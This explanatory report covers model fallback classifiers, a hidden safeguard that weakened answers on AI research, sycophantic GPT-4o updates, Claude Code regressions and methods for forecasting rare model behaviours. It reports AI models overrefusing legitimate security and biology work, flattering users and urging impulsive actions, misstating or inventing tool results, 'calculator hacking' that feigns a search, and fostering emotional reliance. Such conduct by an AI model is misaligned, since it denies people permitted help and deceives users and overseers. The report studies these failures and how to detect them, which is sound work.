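Anthropic describes much of the high-risk category as the everyday work of security professionals. When Fable 5 refuses to help a tester hired by a bank to attack the bank's own systems, the classifier is working as Anthropic designed it. Counts of "false positives" may leave such cases out, even though the tester has done nothing wrong.

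Anthropic set a much wider safety margin for biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary medical questions. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to be rerouted to another model over time. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

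### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

When harmful sessions are rare, most of the sessions that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. In an invented example, 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 99% of harmful sessions and 4% of harmless ones. It would then flag about 40 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

| Invented figures, per 100,000 sessions | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
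|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | 3,996 | 4,095 |

The classifier flags about 4.1% of all sessions, but only about 2.4% of the flagged ones are harmful (99 out of 4,095). In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, h the share of those that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then the harmful share of flagged sessions is

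p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

With p this small, the result depends mostly on f. Raising h from 99% to 100% would barely change it.

The same figures can be used to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the safety margin. Suppose a narrower setting would flag only 90% of harmful sessions but just 1% of harmless ones. The wider setting then catches nine more harmful sessions per 100,000 and diverts 2,997 more harmless ones, or 333 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if the catch prevents an attack on a hospital and the 333 people get slightly worse answers. It seems much harder to justify if Opus 4.8 could have given the same dangerous help anyway, since switching models would then prevent nothing.

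Those 333 people are also not a random sample of users. If biologists and security staff accounted for 2% of sessions, and classifiers flagged 80% of theirs and 2.5% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 2.5%, or 4.05%. A company could accurately report that as "under 5%", even though the specialists would be rerouted away from the advertised model in four out of five sessions.

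Anthropic hasn't published fallback rates by profession, but in its tests the rate varied greatly by task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, more than four times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. These fallbacks also affected Fable 5's score. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that the company considered Fable 5 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 and didn't report separate results.

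### What later updates changed

Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity check, and in August Anthropic loosened the biology check. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic expected far fewer switches to another model when users asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and expected doctors to get more help with clinical tasks.

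In testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for the next version, gives the same figure only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters much more to a virologist than to a patient, because Fable still reroutes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Life scientists can instead apply to a separate vetting programme for access to Mythos with looser biology safeguards.

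If the August update had cut mistaken flags by 85% in the invented example, f would have fallen from 4% to 0.6%. The harmful share of flagged sessions would have risen from 2.4% to about 14%, so about six in seven would still have been harmless.

Anthropic told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Allowing a task reduces blocks even if the classifier gets no better at telling attackers from defenders, so the 60% figure doesn't measure accuracy.

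Fallback has spread to less expensive models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hand offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, which has no fallback for them. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 such a biology question gets the same replacement as an Opus 5.5 user, regardless of what each pays. Anthropic also says it is working to consider "account trust signals" on the Opus models, so two people could eventually send identical requests to the same model and have only one of them rerouted.

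### Different results in the app and the API

When Claude's apps switch a blocked request to another model, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than an outright refusal. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next.

When a classifier blocks a request sent through the API, the developer gets a refusal by default and has to set up any fallback to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a normal response, not an error, with a code showing that a classifier declined the request and, usually, the subject area. If the block comes before any output, the content is empty. For example, if a pharmacy's chatbot runs on Fable 5 through the API and a classifier flags a customer's question about a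 toxic dose, the customer may see a blank reply or a vague apology unless the pharmacy's programmers have planned for refusals. Someone who types the same question into Claude's own app gets an answer from Opus.

The current rules for Fable models also differ by subject.

| Flagged subject | Claude's apps | API, with no fallback set up | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Refusal | No |
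| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Refusal | Yes |
| Building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers | Refusal | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked, no replacement | Refusal | Yes |

The rule in the last row is stricter than at launch, when distillation attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic charges for some refusals to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and limits the charge to areas where it measures few false positives. For biology, the low rate presumably depends on how Anthropic defines a false positive. If a drug developer's question about toxicity is dual-use, blocking it counts as correct, and the developer pays for the refused request.

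When a developer turns fallback on, the people using their product may never learn that a request was switched to another model. The API response identifies the model that answered, but only the developer can pass this on to users. Developers can also undercount the switches. After one fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. No model declined these later requests, so the responses carry no hand-off marker, and the developer has to check another field to detect the switch.

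### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Of the new safeguards at Fable 5's launch, only the limit on AI research gave users no notice. It applied to building advanced language models, including the systems that train them and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic disclosed the limit in the 319-page system card. It originally wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than switch to another model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

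Even with numbers that small, the effect on a few people could be large. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. If they were unusually heavy users and sent 1%, it would still weaken the responses to 3%.

Anthropic had several reasons for the limit. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) later added a national security argument, that Claude shouldn't help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs them.

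Within hours of the launch, researchers objected to the limit and to its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the case that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Howard's argument is serious because the limit slowed only outsiders. The limit makes AI development safer only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it holds back, which Anthropic judged for itself.

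In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard mainly to save time. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives".

This reasoning is coherent, but secrecy also removes the usual way of discovering mistakes. A researcher who gets a poor answer about chip design will probably blame the model or their own prompt, and has no reason to report a wrongful block. Anyone testing Fable 5 on such tasks could have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's real ability. The weakening could also have side effects, since the system card says early prototypes of it made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly in a way that looked like distress. Anthropic monitored for this and found no increase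 in such failures with the version it launched.

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company kept the limit itself, though Willison would have preferred it to drop the limit. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September it said this was one of the areas with low volumes of false positives, but it didn't publish a rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change to a visible safeguard reduced accuracy.

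### OpenAI's rerouting of coding requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback earlier in 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no figure.

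OpenAI's checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a security engineer whose work looked suspicious could get GPT-5.2 even for unrelated tasks. They could regain the newer model by verifying their identity through Trusted Access. OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases, partly because it recognised that vetting wouldn't suit everyone. Anthropic's fallback starts with a particular request and lasts for one conversation.

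OpenAI also began rerouting requests when only a test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a notice about the switch. It promised notices in its other apps within days. Until then, developers could find the responding model in their API logs, but Codex users without the test version might have mistaken GPT-5.2's errors for those of GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike Anthropic with its safeguard on AI development, OpenAI did not intend to hide the change, but the immediate effect on those users was much the same.

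### Rerouting emotionally sensitive conversations

OpenAI also reroutes some messages because it expects the replacement model to answer better, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 are useful as fallbacks because they can do less. In early September 2025, the company announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It argued that reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

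Testing began later that month, and subscribers who had kept using GPT-4o because they liked its manner soon noticed. They complained that the app switched them to another model when they wrote about their feelings, even if they were in no danger, and that they hadn't agreed to this and couldn't turn it off. Some felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

Many of them were probably right about their own conversations. Few emotional messages come from people in a crisis, so a detector sensitive enough to catch most crises will also flag many messages that involve grief, fiction or ordinary complaints. The harm to these users was an abrupt change of tone, often at a personal moment, and a longer wait for the reply.

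OpenAI kept the routing but explained it. During this dispute, Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This was weaker notice than Claude's apps give, since users had to suspect a switch before asking. In early October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and began sending sensitive messages to it, which shortened the wait for a reply.

It is less certain that the routing gave people in distress better answers. The study of psychotic prompts predates it, and OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a newer model can do worse than its predecessor. The benefit of a switch therefore depends on which model takes over, and should be tested again whenever OpenAI changes the model.

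## Updates and retirements of models in use

A model can change many times under the same name. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update changes the behaviour rate r in the exposure formula even if people use the product the same way, so hundreds of millions of people can encounter a new fault within days.

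### How a hosted model changes

A provider can change a hosted model without users installing anything. It can alter the weights by training the model further or by quantizing it, which stores the weights less precisely to reduce computation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists both, along with changes to the system prompt.

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes because it is only text, and so can a careless or malicious employee. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Providers can also change how much the model reasons by default, or the software and processors that run it.

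Companies often A/B test an update first. They give the new version to a small random group of users and compare this group's feedback and usage with those of people who still have the old one. If the results look good, they give the new version to everyone, often in stages. Until the rollout finishes, two people on the same plan may be using different models under the same name.

People who use the app can't decline a model update. Large organisations sometimes get more time. OpenAI moves Enterprise and Edu workspaces to its newest models automatically but lets them turn on some older ones for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. API customers have the most control because providers typically let them pin a version. They do this by requesting a specific release, often labelled with a date, that should stay the same until the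 provider retires it.

Pinning a model version keeps its faults as well as its strengths. If a pharmacy pins its chatbot to a version that gives a wrong answer about a drug interaction, customers will keep getting that answer even after ChatGPT users have a corrected model.

### Silent changes under a fixed name

Pinning works only if the provider doesn't change the pinned version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address customers send requests to. It cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Its proposed remedy includes an automatic gate that tests each update against the customer's own standards and blocks updates that fail. But customers can't block a change the provider has already made on its own servers, so they would also have to repeat the tests on a schedule.

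Chauvin and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. To choose each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded these logarithms. The values fluctuate even if nothing has changed, partly because servers process many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compared each token's average over 24 readings with its average over the next 24, and took the mean difference across tokens. They counted a change only if this difference exceeded 1.0, equivalent to probabilities shifting by a factor of about 2.7, and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

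Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) from ten providers over more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Customers might not expect such changes, since the downloadable weights stay the same, but a company that hosts a model can compress or modify its own copy.

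OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate there would have been about six, so this was probably not luck. Microsoft's Azure, which also hosts OpenAI's models, had two changes on four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o, so a model's stability can depend on who hosts it.

No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers, while Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or show whether answers got better or worse. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary values. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers. But monitoring one endpoint costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for the alternatives the researchers tested, so the method could be used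 to decide when to run a proper test.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented update that went wrong was one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether responses are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed memory and how fresh the training data was.

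Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

The update went out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone by Friday. Tangermann reported in *Flattening Flattery* that ChatGPT told one user "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which could do more harm than compliments. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for about five days, while, according to OpenAI's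 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had tested the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI decided that users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

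The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and flattery can improve all three. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the training had worked as intended. A larger test would have had the same problems and would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI had also put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let personality or reliability problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good, and announce small updates too. It also said it had not focused enough on people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had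 grown over the previous year.

### How many conversations a test needs

If a company does measure the right behaviour, it still needs enough conversations to see a change. Suppose an update raises the rate of a rare fault from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the old rate and q the new one. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test detects a real change of this size four times in five. With these values,

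n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000.

Groups of this size would have, on average, about 24 faulty conversations with the old version and 47 with the new one. The table applies this to a provider the size of ChatGPT in April 2025 and to a hypothetical small one, assuming one conversation per user per week.

| 1% rollout | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1 million |
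| Weekly conversations with the new version | 5 million | 10,000 |
| Time to reach 235,000 | About 8 hours | More than 5 months |
| Extra faulty conversations each week after a full release | 50,000 | 100 |

The large provider could have the test result the same day, while the small one might replace the model before the test ended. The small provider could finish the test in half a week by giving the new version to half its users, but this would expose all of them to any fault the test was meant to contain. Small providers therefore have to rely more on testing before release, or on checking the conversations where the fault is most likely to appear.

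Real tests need more data than this because the calculation assumes the company can recognise every faulty conversation. If the fault classifier also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, the flagged share rises only from about 11 to 12 in 10,000, and each group needs about 1.8 million conversations. A company that tracks 100 behaviours at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms per update. Dividing the significance level by 100 would prevent most of them but raise the original requirement from 235,000 conversations per group to about 560,000.

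Common faults are far easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 conversations in each group. If GPT-4o's flattery was as common as users' complaints suggested, OpenAI could have found it with a very small test that measured flattery.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. At first, neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, which also affected Anthropic's Cowork product and its toolkit for building agents.

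| Dates | Change | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly weaker results, shorter waits |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A system prompt instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

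Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models themselves were not the cause. Anthropic said the API was unaffected, so a company that tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

Users were only partly right that the changes had been quiet. Anthropic explained the first one in a message inside the product and later added notices on how to reverse it, but most people kept the medium setting. Anthropic also said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the weights, but it deliberately chose a default that had scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests, because some users were waiting so long that the app seemed frozen. It restored the higher setting after users said they would rather wait.

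The second change was an accident. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made Claude Code delete it again on every turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner. The code had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid the effect from staff, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

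An outside analysis supports the users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun editing code straight away, with less reasoning, instead of researching it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but InfoQ considered the symptoms a close match.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the overall pattern was hard to read. Suppose 10% of sessions sit idle for an hour and the bug doubles complaints in those sessions from 2% to 4%. Complaints across all sessions then rise only from 2% to 2.2%, and detecting that takes about 81,000 sessions in each group. A company that already suspected idle sessions would need only about 1,100 of them in each group, drawn from about 11,000 sessions of all kinds. Reports from individual users can lead a company to suspect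 the right sessions, and Anthropic said specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults.

Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the same version as customers, to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to release risky changes gradually. The prompt instruction, which limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, had passed several weeks of internal tests before a wider set of evaluations found the 3% drop.

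Complaints returned in November 2026, this time about machine learning research. Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Pietro Schirano, a developer, had written that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. Levytam (2026) reported in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that Anthropic also attributed some of the reports to overcaution in the model and said it had removed Fable 5's hidden research safeguards in June. A user who gets a worse answer can't tell whether a serving-time safeguard, a limit from training or ordinary error caused it. Pinning a model version protects the user from later changes but doesn't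 remove limits already in that version.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Companies eventually retire even the models that people like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described as known for its people-pleasing style. Others told OpenAI they needed more time to move creative work to another model.

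On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to an OpenAI help page, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. GPT-4o remained available in the API.

The figure of 0.1% makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. It represents 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If the percentage covers all users, including free users who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among subscribers was much higher. For example, if 5% of users paid, it would have been 2%. Some people probably used the model only once or twice a week, so a daily count would miss them on most days. Few people change a default, so those who kept selecting an old model presumably cared about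 it more than most users care about theirs.

The argument for keeping GPT-4o is that these users had built habits and projects around a product they paid for, and some turned to it for emotional support. Losing it suddenly could hurt the most dependent users most. A newer model that scores better on every test can still be worse for someone who values a particular manner. OpenAI accepted part of this argument. It said the feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

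OpenAI argued that retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. Safety is another argument for retirement, because every model left in service needs its own monitoring and fixes. GPT-4o had already shown that it could become very flattering, and in the study of psychotic prompts it did no better than its successor. Users may grow attached to a model because it tends to agree with them, so their attachment is weak evidence that it is good for them. Thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI in April 2025 for the same reason.

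The safety argument justifies retiring the model eventually, but not abruptly. Subscribers had six months after GPT-4o's return to find a replacement, but only 15 days' notice of the final date. Continued API access mostly helped people who could program or find an app that used it. Anyone who switched to such an app could keep talking to GPT-4o, but the app presumably didn't reroute sensitive messages to another model as ChatGPT did.

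## Predicting before release how often users will meet a behaviour

When a developer replaces one model with another, users meet a different set of faults. An A/B test can measure the new faults, but only by exposing some users to them. To decide before any users are exposed, the developer needs to forecast r, the behaviour rate in the exposure formula. This is difficult mainly because deployment is so much larger in scale than testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

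### What clean tests can rule out

A fault with rate p occurs at least once in n independent responses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with one user's messages. The table applies this formula to a test of 10,000 prompts and to 2.5 billion messages, roughly ChatGPT's daily traffic according to the United Nations University's summary.

| Fault rate | Chance of at least one case in 10,000 tests | Expected cases in 2.5 billion messages |
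|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 250,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 25 |

A fault that occurs once in a million messages would almost certainly get through the test and then appear about 2,500 times on the first day.

If all 10,000 tests are clean, the developer can still put an upper limit on the rate. The usual limit is the rate p at which N tests would have only a 5% chance of all being clean, so (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p ≈ 3/N when p is small. For 10,000 clean tests, the 95% confidence limit is about 0.03%, which still allows 750,000 cases a day. Lowering the limit to one case a day would take 7.5 billion clean tests.

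Even this limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real messages. Ten thousand prompts made from 100 templates give a developer less information than 10,000 written independently. If the testers chose prompts for their difficulty, the limit doesn't apply to everyday use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, learned more from each test query by measuring how likely it was to produce the behaviour. A model picks its words partly at random, so a question it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a random response to it shows the behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the maximum is likely to rise as people send more queries.

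To forecast that maximum, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b are constants. The highest scores then lie on a straight line when plotted against log n. Extreme value theory gives some support for this, because the largest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger n.

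In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 cuts the number of zeros in that probability by a third, from six to four. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts the remaining number by a third.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
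|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, a test with one response per query would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour, but someone who sent 100,000 such queries would probably find one that produces it about once in 60 tries.

The same line gives the chance of at least one harmful response when people send each query once. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful response, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal.

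For the main experiments, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get a model to give instructions. They usually counted only one specific harmful sentence as the behaviour, since they could calculate its probability from the model's probabilities for each token. They then used as few as 100 queries to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

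The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses presumably raised their average error. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the researchers' method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

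In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the dangerous instructions, which is closer to what an attacker would want. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose a bad answer to a multiple-choice question, such as the power-seeking one. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The difference was smaller when no test prompt had made the bad answer the likelier one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases the average errors were 14 points and 18 points.

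The extrapolation covered at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 tests to 2.5 billion messages would cover more than six, and ten data points are a weak basis for extrapolating that far. But n counts only queries of the tested kind. If one message in 100,000 asked for help with a weapon, a service with 2.5 billion daily messages would get 25,000 such requests a day, which is within the range the researchers tested. A developer needs data on real traffic to know that share. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users' queries differ from the testers'.

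### Replaying past conversations

Researchers at OpenAI started from real traffic instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close to real use as possible.
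3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have another model grade the responses under fixed instructions. The share that shows a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real responses in the same way and compare.

The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. All came from the reasoning ("Thinking") versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven involve harmful content or vulnerable users, and the other nine mostly involve deception. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

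| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

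The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 170 cases per 10 million responses, but the real rate was 3,520, about 21 times as high. The simulation also missed the rise in responses that encourage emotional reliance. Such responses could do lasting harm to the people who receive them.

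Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI wasn't tracking it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and found that the search would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than one the developer could make with less effort. OpenAI already tests new models on "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and these prompts predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in seven.

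Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, simulation was right in nine out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven out of ten. It's fair to count them, since a test that every model passes can't predict a change, but the narrower gap better shows how simulation compares with a test that still produces failures.

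To compare rates as well as directions, the researchers converted GPT-5.4's results on the challenging prompts into expected rates, using a line fitted to three earlier models. Simulation was closer to the observed rates than these prompt-based estimates in six of nine categories. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

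Simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Simulation was closer on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends mostly on three behaviours. Simulation's success on tool results and its failure on made-up facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Simulation was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these behaviours, but nobody can identify them in advance.

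The GPT-5.4 figures above come from forecasts registered after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first set did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the challenging prompts).

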